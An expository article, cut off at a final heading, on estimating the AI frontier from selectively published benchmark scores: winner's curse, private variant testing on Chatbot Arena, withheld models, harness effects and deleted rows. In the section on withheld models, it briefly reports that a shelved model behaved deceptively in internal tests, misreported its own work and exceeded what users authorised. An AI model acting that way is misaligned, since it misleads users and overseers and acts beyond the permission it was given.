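# Estimating the AI frontier from selectively published benchmark results

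## What a benchmark history records and what a frontier estimate means

AI researchers compare systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a system's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Public tables called leaderboards rank systems by score. Someone who wants to know how good AI has become at mathematics or programming will probably look at the top score, and will probably predict how good it will be in two years by extending the trend in past top scores.

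The best score on record can understate or overstate the best ability that exists. Some strong systems never appear on a leaderboard because their developers keep them private, and the top-ranked system often owes part of its lead to luck on the particular questions. Estimating the AI frontier (roughly, what the best systems can do at a given date) therefore requires inference from selectively published scores. It also requires a definition, since people use "frontier" for at least three quantities, which can have quite different values.

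### How a result reaches the public record

A developer builds a system, often in several variants, and privately runs some of them on the benchmark. It then submits one or more to a leaderboard, or reports a score itself in a paper or launch announcement. The leaderboard's operators run the system or accept the developer's score, and add a row to the table, though they may later remove that row.

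A result can drop out at any of these steps, and outsiders rarely see it happen. Before one release, Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama-4 model on a platform that ranks models by head-to-head contests, and released the best one. Yang and Chen (2026) use this case, reported in earlier research, as their reference point in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* They study a situation in which the public sees one submitted score next to a competitor's, but not the losing variants, how many there were, or how similar they were to one another.

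The record also depends on how operators run their leaderboards. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that many leaderboards are not updated regularly and may omit newly released models, and that some benchmarks have several leaderboards that score the same test in different ways. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme in which developers submit models and the agency tests them on data that developers cannot see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, 2026). This guards against test questions leaking into the training data but does less about selection, since developers still choose which models to submit.

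A *benchmark history* is the dated public record of systems' scores on one benchmark. A *snapshot* is what the leaderboard showed on one date, such as the three rows visible on 1 March. The *candidate pool* behind a snapshot is every system that could have appeared in it, whether or not it did. In this example, the pool would include the three listed systems and two models that a company finished in February but kept private. The *selection rule* is whatever process determines which results become visible and stay visible.

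### Scores, abilities and some statistical terms

A score describes performance on particular questions. *True ability* is the average score a system would get over unlimited tasks of the benchmark's kind. A system with a true ability of 80% might get 78% on one set of 400 questions and 83% on another. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the agency's publication on evaluation statistics, makes the same distinction, calling performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence to conclude that they differ in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy have extra uncertainty from the selection of test questions.

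The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true ability it estimates. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise treats the average over the questions as an approximation to the expected score. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, where *p* is the true ability and *N* the number of questions. At 80% ability, it is 2 percentage points for 400 questions and about 1.1 for the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

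Inferring ability from a score involves three more terms. Suppose a system answers 8 of 10 questions correctly, and its true ability can only be 50% or 80%.

- The *likelihood* is the probability of that result under each possible ability: about 4% if the ability is 50%, about 30% if it is 80%.
- The *prior* is the probability that the analyst gives each ability before seeing the result, say one half each.
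- The *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives about 87% for the higher ability.

In practice, analyses spread the prior over a whole range of abilities instead of two values. *Don't Pass@k* does this for language models and replaces the average score with posterior estimates of a model's underlying success probability. The small calculation above also assumes that the developer would have published the result however it turned out. Statistical models of publication bias drop this assumption by including the selection rule in the likelihood.

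*Coverage* is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. If an analyst computes a 95% interval for each of a hundred systems, about 95 of the intervals should contain that system's true ability. This holds for systems the analyst picked without looking at the scores, but not for the system that came top. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that a candidate is most likely to win when its result is unusually large, so the winner's result tends to lie above its true mean, and the standard interval around that result contains the true mean less often than its stated rate. Statisticians call this tendency the *winner's curse*. It occurs wherever people measure many things and report on the best. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, list the abilities of top-ranked leaderboard models as one application,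 along with the most promising treatments in clinical trials.

### Three quantities that share the name "frontier"

This invented example has five systems and a benchmark of 400 questions. Systems A, B and C are on the leaderboard. D's developer uses it internally and has published nothing about it. E is a variant that its developer tried once and never submitted. In practice, nobody would have the data in the last column.

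| System | On the leaderboard? | Score | True ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 81% | 78% |
| B | yes | 79% | 80% |
| C | yes | 72% | 71% |
| D | no | 85% | 86% |
| E | no | 71% | 74% |

The *published frontier* is the highest score on public record, here 81%. Charts of AI progress nearly always plot it. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), a study of how records fall in several fields, defines its frontier the same way, as the largest value among all attempts so far. Its data cover the full sequence of attempts in each field, including 589,081 records from Formula 1 racing, so they also include the many performances below the frontier, which a leaderboard reader often cannot see.

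The *true ability of the top-scoring system*, A, is 78%. By chance, A scored about one and a half standard errors above its long-run average. The 78% is the figure that matters to someone buying A to use it.

The *underlying frontier* is the highest true ability among a stated set of systems on a given date. Over all five systems it is 86%, the ability of D. Over the three public ones it is 80%, the ability of B, which is not the system in the top row. The set should include only released systems if the question is what the public can use today, and unreleased ones too if the question is what AI can do at all. A single training run also leaves behind many half-finished versions of a model, and it is not obvious which of them should count as systems.

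So the published 81% is 3 points too high for A's true ability, 1 point too high for the best public system and 5 points too low for the best system in existence. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on choosing the best treatment from an experiment, give an identity that ties such errors together. They call the excess of the top result over the winner's own true mean the selective winner's curse, and its excess over the best true mean the global one. The difference between the two is the regret, meaning the amount lost by choosing the apparent winner instead of the real one:

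selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

Among the three public systems this gives 3 − 1 = 2, and B is 2 points better than A. The identity is arithmetic, so it still holds when D and E are included, but the second term becomes negative, giving 3 − (−5) = 8. When the analyst sees every candidate and each score is right on average, the top score cannot on average fall below the best true ability. That guarantee no longer holds once a strong system is missing from the table, because the shortfall from the missing system can outweigh the excess from luck. Knowing that publication is selective therefore does not settle whether the published frontier overestimates or underestimates the underlying one.

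These are errors in a single case. *Bias* is the average error over many repetitions, and an estimate can be biased for one target and unbiased for another. Suppose the operators doubt A's score and run A again on 400 fresh questions. The new score is unbiased for A's true ability because it would average 78 over many such reruns. But since it measures only A, it is biased downward by 2 points as an estimate of the underlying frontier over the three public systems, and by 8 points as an estimate of the frontier over all five.

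van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, works this out for a common remedy, cross-validation, which uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another part to score it. The separate score is typically fair to whichever system won. Yet as an estimate of the highest true mean it is too low on average whenever a weaker system has some chance of winning the first part. He adds, from earlier proofs that cover the normal distribution among others, that no estimator of the highest true mean is unbiased whatever the true means happen to be. A claim to have produced an "unbiased frontier estimate" therefore needs a target attached, and if the target is the underlying frontier it needs some assumptions about the abilities as well.

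A test, like an estimate, concerns a specific quantity. Yang and Chen test whether a provider has a real advantage over a fixed competitor when the provider may have tried many variants and submitted the luckiest. A claim that passes their test is evidence that some variant in the provider's private family truly beats the competitor, though not necessarily the variant on the leaderboard.

### The frontier gap and the time to near-plateau

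Scores on a benchmark cannot rise for ever. The *ceiling* is the highest score that the benchmark allows in practice, and it can lie below 100% because some of the answers in the official key are wrong. The *frontier gap* is the ceiling minus the underlying frontier, or, at time *t*,

*g*(*t*) = *C* − *F*(*t*),

where *C* is the ceiling and *F*(*t*) the highest true ability in the stated set. If the invented benchmark has a ceiling of 96%, the frontier gap over all five systems is 10 points. The *time to near-plateau*, written T_g, is the time at which the gap falls below a threshold that the analyst has fixed in advance, such as 2 points.

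Suppose the gap halves every year. It then takes about 2.3 years to shrink from 10 points to 2. An analyst who uses the published 81% instead of the underlying frontier starts from a gap of 15 points and gets about 2.9 years. The two forecasts use the same model of progress and differ by seven months only because they measure the gap from different scores.

Forecasters want the gap because it measures how much room for improvement the test can still register, and they want T_g because it gives the date when that room is nearly gone. Akhtar and Reuel describe saturation as the point at which benchmarks stop measuring progress, and note that benchmarks inform consequential decisions in AI governance, including those under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act. Regulators who rely on a test and the people who must build its successor can both use some warning of when it will stop distinguishing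 the best systems. A near-plateau in this sense is a property of the benchmark, and the systems may keep improving in ways that the test is too easy to detect.

A flat stretch in the published frontier is weak evidence that T_g has arrived. Progress may only have paused, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* leaves separating real saturation from temporary plateaus to future work. The developers of the best systems may also have stopped submitting to a test that no longer makes their systems look good, in which case the flat stretch reflects the selection rule.

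### Where the problem comes from

Statisticians studied selective records long before AI leaderboards existed. *Sampling models for selective inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2025) traces the subject to R. A. Fisher, who in 1934 studied sampling bias in research on albinism, where an observation's chance of entering the data depended on the observation itself. The best-known version in science is publication bias, which Robert Rosenthal described in 1979 as the "file drawer" effect. García Rasines and Young give a stylised example in which the true effect is zero, several researchers test for it independently, and only those whose first test is positive publish. The literature then fills with overstated effects, even though every published paper may be honest.

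Sports records pose a similar problem because they also consist of the best performances. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (2025) estimates the fastest times that men and women could ever run. It uses sprinters' annual bests from 1991 onward, up to five per athlete, taken from the all-time top lists of World Athletics, the sport's governing body. The limit it estimates is more like a benchmark's ceiling than the underlying frontier. The sprint data also have an advantage over most AI leaderboards because the rule for inclusion is public and simple. A sprinter must run fast enough in a recognised race.

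Work applying this kind of reasoning to AI leaderboards is recent and consists mainly of three 2026 papers by one researcher, Yanan Long, whose results are mixed and in part negative. *Frontier Inference Under Repeated Partial Reporting* takes the unobserved frontier as the target, defines T_g, and considers leaderboards that show only the few highest scores at each date. *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations* studies the public archives of actual leaderboards, including LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and treats them as a selective time series shaped by reporting rules, benchmark revisions and missing results. *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting* treats the same problem as a decision problem in which an evaluator must act on the available snapshots and mistakes in one direction are worse than mistakes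 in the other.

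## Finding out what the record leaves out: submission, reporting and removal

Selection can affect a benchmark result at three points. Developers decide which systems to submit. They or outside testers then decide which tests, settings and figures to report, and later the leaderboard's operators decide which rows to keep. Some of these choices raise the published frontier and others lower it.

Rows that a leaderboard's operators delete are also easier to discover than models that a developer never shares, because old copies of the leaderboard usually still contain the deleted rows. An unshared model may leave no public sign except a skipped version number.

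### Submission: several private tries behind one row

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, which now goes by the name Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn these votes, or "battles", into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a positive strength π_i and puts the probability that it beats model *j* at

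P(*i* beats *j*) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

A model twice as strong as its opponent should win two out of three battles. Arena publishes this strength as a rescaled score, such as 1,052.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the platform with data on about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. The operators' public datasets leave out battles with private models, so to find those models, the researchers collected about 5,800 random battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. When a model kept naming the same company, the researchers attributed it to that company.

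They counted 27 private models from Meta (the Llama 4 variants mentioned earlier), 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta models on the platform's separate vision leaderboard brought the company's total to 43. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. The three months also fell just before Meta released Llama 4, so the counts may understate how much other companies test over a full year. The researchers could not see the private models' final scores, so outsiders do not know how much Meta gained by choosing among its variants.

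Several authors work at Cohere, which submitted its own models to the leaderboard in 2024 and 2025, and they disclose this interest. They began the study after noticing that one of these models, Aya Expanse, appeared in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals. Cohere then submitted four private variants so that the authors could measure the benefit of private testing.

In one experiment they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different aliases without telling the operators that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained several places without a better model. In the other experiment they entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The variants scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models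 between them.

Meta's highest score would have been the same if the platform had published all 27, but readers would have known that it was the best of 27 and could have discounted it. Readers who see only one score will probably assume it came from a single try and make no allowance for the winner's curse.

### LMArena's reply and its later rules

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the study, mainly the size of the gain from picking the best of several variants. Singh and colleagues had simulated a provider whose variants average 1,200 points. They put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, figures that can hardly both describe the same simulation. LMArena replied that the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and estimated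 the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

LMArena has an interest in a low figure, but its criticism of the simulation is sound. The 100-point gain also overstates the error in the winner's score, because the simulated variants differ in true skill and part of the gain comes from finding a better model.

LMArena also argues that the error fades as new votes come in after release. This is true of the error due to luck. Suppose lucky votes during 3,000 private battles raised a variant's score by 10 points. After another 3,000 battles with new voters, the excess should be about 5 points. A score computed from the new votes alone would have none of it, like the rerun of system A in the earlier example.

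LMArena's answer on the identical copies is weaker. It attributes the difference in their scores to ordinary statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlap, and the intervals in the second version of the paper do overlap. But a developer who keeps the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise, and we would expect overlapping intervals in that case too.

LMArena says that any provider may test as many variants as its system has capacity for, and that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also says that from January 2025 it tested nine pre-release models for Cohere, including vision models, which was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This is a fair answer to the charge of favouritism, though it does not show whether smaller laboratories knew of the option. For estimating the frontier, the number of variants tested for each leaderboard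 entry matters more than who was allowed to test them, and equal access would not reveal that number.

Private testing may also help a developer because each variant collects visitors' prompts. The share of prompts that Singh and colleagues collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. To test the effect of such data, they trained three versions of one model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. An AI model compared their answers with a fixed opponent's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the platform, and the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

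LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the 112% relative gain does not carry over to Arena scores. This is a sound objection to the size of the gain but a weaker one to its direction, since the training helped on Arena-like prompts and did not improve MMLU scores. A model trained this way has a higher true ability on this benchmark, but it would be a mistake to treat the increase as general progress.

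Another disagreement is mostly about the definition of an open model. LMArena complained that the paper put open models' share of the platform's data at 8.8% when the right figure was 40.9%. The paper's second version gives 29.7% for models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

The rules have changed since. LMArena first promised to mark a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The policy that LMArena (2025) published that September is broader and vaguer. It labels every model that received votes before its release as "preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes arrive. The current policy, from Arena (2026), keeps this rule and adds that once the operators start testing a public model, they will not stop the test and will publish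 the score.

Little has changed for unreleased models. The operators still send the results only to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing, and the policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants tested at a time, for example at three. Neither measure is in place, so in 2026, as in 2025, readers cannot see the pool of candidates from which a listed model was chosen.

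One new rule addresses a different problem, in which the model on the leaderboard is not the one released. In April 2025 LMArena said that its Llama 4 entry was a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and it added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. Arena now offers developers a route for early public releases if they confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release. If the model turns out to differ, the operators remove it until they can retest it.

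### Models that developers withhold

Withholding a strong model has the opposite effect on the record. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. It was also better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

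At that point, a model existed that was apparently stronger than its public predecessor in at least one respect, but it did not appear on any public leaderboard. This doesn't affect estimates that cover only released systems, but it means the published frontier was probably too low as an estimate for all existing systems. It is hard to say by how much, because the press reports give no benchmark scores for the model, and better performance on long tasks need not mean a higher score on every test.

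Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model seems likely to be at least as capable as the scrapped one, though OpenAI has not shown this. If it is, the public record caught up after about seven weeks, plus however long GPT-6.1 Astra had existed before the announcement.

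A reader could have suspected the gap from the version numbers alone. OpenAI's list of releases includes GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, but no GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company had numbered its models differently and said nothing to the press, readers would not have had even that clue. The known cases of withholding are therefore a minimum, and they come disproportionately from companies that talk about their decisions.

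Shorter delays of the same kind affect models that do reach the public. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, refers to an earlier assessment of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability and explains that the model needs stronger safeguards because it is the first to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) covered the launch two days later. If the most capable models need the longest checks before release, the missing rows will tend to be at the top of the ability range, where they affect a frontier estimate most.

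### Reporting: which test, which settings, which figure

The next choice, after submission, is what to report. Suppose a tester runs one model twice on the same benchmark and changes only the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its moves. The model scores 60% with a standard harness that treats every developer's models alike, and 98% with one designed around this model's strengths.

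Both of these invented scores would be correct for what they measure. But one is 40 points below the 100% ceiling and the other is 2 points below it, so someone using the higher score might declare the benchmark nearly solved. Luck in the choice of questions would rarely produce a difference this large.

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) argues that a leaderboard row for an AI agent describes a whole configuration, including the base model; the prompts, tools and control code around it; the stopping rule; the method for judging success; and the budget. On tau2-bench, an agent benchmark, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds raises scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over a single attempt. On AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when human experts judge success, but GPT-4o ranks first when a small AI model does.

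The definition of the underlying frontier has to state which configurations it covers, as well as which models. A score from a favourable set-up overstates performance under ordinary settings, while a record restricted to ordinary settings can understate what the best available set-up could achieve. The direction of the error therefore depends on which of these the reader wants to estimate.

Choosing which benchmarks to report has a different effect, because leaving out a score cannot raise the highest score in the table. If developers skip the tests on which their systems do badly, the average published score rises but the highest stays the same. If the developer of the strongest system has lost interest in a test and publishes no score, the published frontier for that test is too low.

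How much information is missing in total? Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, a group that includes Yanan Long, gathered about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. A complete grid would have nearly 3.7 million model–benchmark pairs, so fewer than 3% have a result. Most of the empty cells are probably harmless, since nobody needs to run every small model on every specialised test. The figures on the filled cells are more worrying:

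- Only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs, so there is usually no second measurement to compare.
- At least one setting that a reader would need to reproduce the result is missing in 96.5% of cases.
- Where a developer and an outside tester reported on the same thing, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

When several organisations reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. That small group may well be unusual, since popular models and contested results attract more testers. Even so, the disagreement is a reason not to treat a lone self-reported score as precise merely because nobody has contradicted it.

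### Results that arrive late

Benchmark histories often draw on academic papers, which tend to test models well behind the best of their time. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that test language models on applied tasks, many of them medical. It compared the best model in each paper with the best public model at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150.

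The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. Gringras and Salahshoor gave the figure as 10.85 in the abstract of an earlier version, from May 2026, but replaced it in their September revision. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The 10.45-point estimate depends heavily on test dates that most of the papers do not give. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text include them. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assume a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that is later. Among the 746 usable papers with a stated date, the median gap is 3.52 points. Authors careful enough to report a date may also be more likely to choose a recent model, so 3.52 cannot simply be taken as the corrected value, but readers should hesitate to quote 10.45 without also giving 3.52.

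A smaller uncertainty is which model was used in papers that give only the name "ChatGPT", without a version. The main analysis counts these as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Guessing the model from the date instead lowers the median to 9.01.

The gap is also not entirely due to publication delay, because some researchers deliberately test a cheaper version of the best model, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o is available. In May the authors attributed about a quarter of the gap to peer review, but they write in the revision that outside data on publication delays cannot determine the share. The headline figure leaves out the time between testing and publication. Measured against the best model in the month of publication, the average gap grew from 7.64 points in April 2023 to 22.46 in April 2026.

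A history that relies on such papers will therefore place the frontier too low, by a growing margin. This is true even of a history that covers only public systems, because stronger models were already available when the papers were published. The delay does not make any individual score wrong. Leaderboard operators who test new models on release avoid much of this problem, so a leaderboard is the better source where one exists.

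### Removal: rows that vanish and scores that freeze

Results that reach the record can later leave it. Singh and colleagues found that Arena's operators had reduced the share of battles to nearly zero for 205 of the 243 public models in their audit. The platform's code listed only 47 models as deprecated, meaning officially retired. If both counts refer to the same 243 models, at least 9 models are in both groups, and between 158 and 196 were retired without being listed.

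LMArena retired 87.8% of models with open weights and 89% of fully open-source ones, against 80% of proprietary models. In its reply, LMArena did not dispute these counts and promised to mark retired models explicitly. Arena now says that it lists all of them publicly, which answers the complaint about secrecy. Its policy does not include the authors' other request, that it retire equal shares of open and proprietary models.

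A model retired in this way may stay on the leaderboard, but its score stops reflecting new battles while the mix of prompts keeps changing. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the platform's total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model was good at Russian or Chinese but retired early, its score would reflect little of that strength.

A simulation of model removal used four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind and only 20% of the time on the second. Early battles use mostly the first kind and later ones mostly the second. When all four models stay in, the ratings reflect both. When D leaves halfway, its rating is too low because it misses the tasks that suit it. The ranking of the other three also changes, since each Bradley–Terry rating depends on the opponents a model has faced.

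In a second simulation, with seven models, the researchers restricted which models could be compared until the comparisons split into poorly connected groups, and the ratings put several models in the wrong order. They chose the win rates and pairings themselves, so the simulations show that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's. Arena states that it reweights battles so that unequal sampling does not bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for pairs that are compared too often or too rarely, but it cannot supply votes on new prompts for a retired model.

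Deleting low-scoring models from a leaderboard does not change the current top score. Arena's stated reasons for retiring models mostly apply to those that have a newer version or that several cheaper models outperform, and these are seldom the leaders. But under the 2026 policy, the operators also remove a newly launched model if its developer does not keep it accessible for 30 days, and such a model could well rank first.

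Deletion distorts estimates of the past frontier more than estimates of the current one. Suppose the best system scored 60% in January 2025 and the best in January 2026 scores 75%. If the operators have since deleted the 2025 system, and the best remaining score from that month is 52%, today's table will show a rise of 23 points when the real rise was 15.

Sometimes a whole leaderboard is lost. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, collected 1,045 working leaderboards for large AI models. Of 379 leaderboards on the hosting site Hugging Face, they discarded 101 because persistent errors made them unusable and 94 because they were duplicates, some of them near-copies of Chatbot Arena. Duplicates can mislead anyone combining sources, because one result can look like two independent ones.

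Benchmark revisions are harder to classify. When operators correct wrong answers in the official key, capable systems tend to score higher, and the highest achievable score rises too. If the operators rescore only current systems, the old and new scores in the same column come from different versions of the test. Missing dates can also distort a trend in either direction. Dating a result by its publication places it too late, while using the model's release date places it too early if the score came from a later, better harness.

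### Rebuilding a dated history

The table below shows the direction of each error, assuming a reader takes the top score at face value. The underlying frontier here covers all existing systems, released or not.

| Mechanism | Top score compared with its holder's true ability | Top score compared with the underlying frontier | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes the best of several private variants | too high | pushed up | anonymous entries, "preliminary" labels, a score that falls with fresh votes |
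| Developer withholds a strong model | no effect | too low | skipped version numbers, announcements, press reports |
| Tester uses a favourable harness or counts several attempts | too high for ordinary settings | either way, depending on the configurations in the set | two scores for one model, missing settings |
| Developer of a strong system skips the benchmark | no effect | too low | an empty cell |
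| Paper tests an old or cheap model | no effect | too low | release date long before publication date |
| Operators delete weak rows | no effect | no effect, though the average of visible rows rises | earlier snapshots |
| Operators delete a current or former leader | no effect on the remaining scores | too low at the dates concerned | earlier snapshots |
| Score freezes while the test changes | either way | either way | few recent battles, a changelog |
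| Result has no date or the wrong one | no effect | either way at a given date | only a publication date |

These errors can occur together, and adding up the entries does not give a net sign.

An analyst can recover some removed results, and sometimes reveal selective submission and reporting, by rebuilding a leaderboard's history from old snapshots. Singh and colleagues recovered about 14,300 records from January 2024 to April 2025 using the leaderboard's commit history on Hugging Face, which logs every saved change. Where no such log exists, archived web pages can serve the same purpose. It helps to combine all the snapshots and keep rows that are missing from later ones.

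Snapshots give intervals instead of exact dates. If a system is missing on 1 March and present on 1 April, it appeared sometime in March, and the log should keep both dates. It should also keep the score from every snapshot, since Arena-style ratings can change after matches between other models.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| First seen | the first snapshot with the row, and the last one before it |
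| Last seen | the last snapshot with the row, the first one without it, and any stated reason for removal |
| Version | the exact name of the model, and the version of the benchmark including the subset and metric |
| Harness | tools, prompts, reasoning setting, number of attempts and the method for judging success |
| Who ran it | the developer, an outside tester or both together |
| Display rule | the conditions for appearing at that date, such as "public models with at least 1,000 votes" or "ten highest scores only" |

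Filling in the version field takes more work than it seems to. Reuel and colleagues found one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places. Benchmark names are just as imprecise. A GPT-5 score of 99.4% "on MATH" came from one part of MATH-500, a 500-question version of the benchmark. Reuel and colleagues' scheme keeps such results separate by filing every score under five levels, from the family of benchmarks down to the metric.

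A row for each system that has no score is also useful. GPT-6.1 Astra would get an entry with the date of OpenAI's announcement, the reason for withholding the model and an empty score. Meta's private variants would get a note that Meta tried at least 27 before launching Llama 4. A statistical model can use both facts later, even though neither would appear on a leaderboard.

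## How far noise inflates the top score

Because of the winner's curse, the top score on a leaderboard would usually be too high even if the leaderboard included every system that anyone tested, with the right date and settings for each. The inflation is large when many systems of similar ability are tested on few questions, and small when one system is far ahead.

### The highest of several equal scores

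Suppose ten systems all have a true ability of 80%, and each answers its own random set of 500 questions. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so scores of 78% and 82% would be unremarkable. The highest score falls below 80% only if all ten systems are unlucky, which happens about one time in a thousand.

To find the average excess, measure each score in standard errors above or below the true ability. With 500 questions, these results closely follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Write φ(x) for the height of the curve at x, Φ(x) for the probability that one result is at most x, and J for the number of systems. The highest result is at most x only when all J results are. The results are independent, so we multiply their probabilities:

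P(highest ≤ x) = Φ(x)^J

The slope of this function is the probability density of the highest result, J φ(x) Φ(x)^(J−1). Averaging x over that density gives the expected maximum:

e_J = ∫ x · J φ(x) Φ(x)^(J−1) dx

For two systems, the integral equals 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger pools, a computer can evaluate it numerically. Multiplying the integral by the standard error converts it to percentage points.

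| Equal systems | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Inflation at 80% ability on 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.8 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in decision analysis. An organisation that ranks its options by estimated value and picks the top one tends to be disappointed.

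### A growing pool can look like progress

If the leaderboard has 10 of these equal systems in one year and 100 two years later, the expected top score rises from 82.8% to 84.5%. The published frontier has risen by 1.7 points while the underlying frontier has stayed at 80%. A reader would see a series of new records, each set by a real system, and might well extrapolate the trend.

Each added system inflates the top score less as the pool grows. Going from 100 systems to 1,000 adds only another 1.3 points, although it takes 900 new systems, compared with 90 to go from 10 to 100.

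Noise distorts the trend in top scores only if the inflation changes over time. A growing pool of systems increases the inflation, but rising ability can reduce it, because the standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%. At 95% ability on 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.0 point, and the top score among 100 equally able systems is about 2.4 points too high. So if the pool grew from 10 to 100 while true ability rose from 80% to 95%, the inflation would fall from 2.8 points to 2.4, and the published frontier would slightly understate the progress. The 1.7 points of false progress apply when ability stands still, which is also when a false trend would mislead a forecaster most.

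### Shared questions and unequal abilities

Real leaderboards depart from this example in two ways that reduce the inflation. One is that the systems usually answer the same questions. If a benchmark happens to contain easy questions, every score goes up, and this shared luck does not help one system overtake another. Suppose the correlation between any two systems' errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Only a share 1 − ρ of the variance then separates the systems, and the expected inflation becomes

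inflation = e_J × standard error × √(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, inflation for 100 systems falls from 4.5 points to 3.2, and false progress falls from 1.7 points to 1.2.

Scores from different prompts for the same model are far from independent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behave like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. In its tests, a correction that treated every prompt as independent lowered the top score so much that the result was less accurate than the uncorrected score. However, the estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 may be too low. The preprint also reports a winning score that was 8.8 points too high with 100 prompts and 100 questions. The standard error in that case is at most 5 points. Even at that maximum, it would take about 16 prompts to produce such an excess, under the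 formula for equal, independent candidates.

The other difference is that systems have unequal abilities. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and 500 tasks. When the true abilities are 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score is on average 1.25 points too high, almost as much as for two equal models, and in the simulation the weaker model wins 43% of the time. When they are 50% and 60%, the inflation is less than 0.01 points, because the weaker model hardly ever wins and so luck rarely decides which score is the top one.

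*Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some figures that came from a faulty simulation, but the corrected figures still show that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values become more spread out. A long leaderboard may therefore have only a few systems with a serious chance of coming first.

### Estimating the inflation on a real leaderboard

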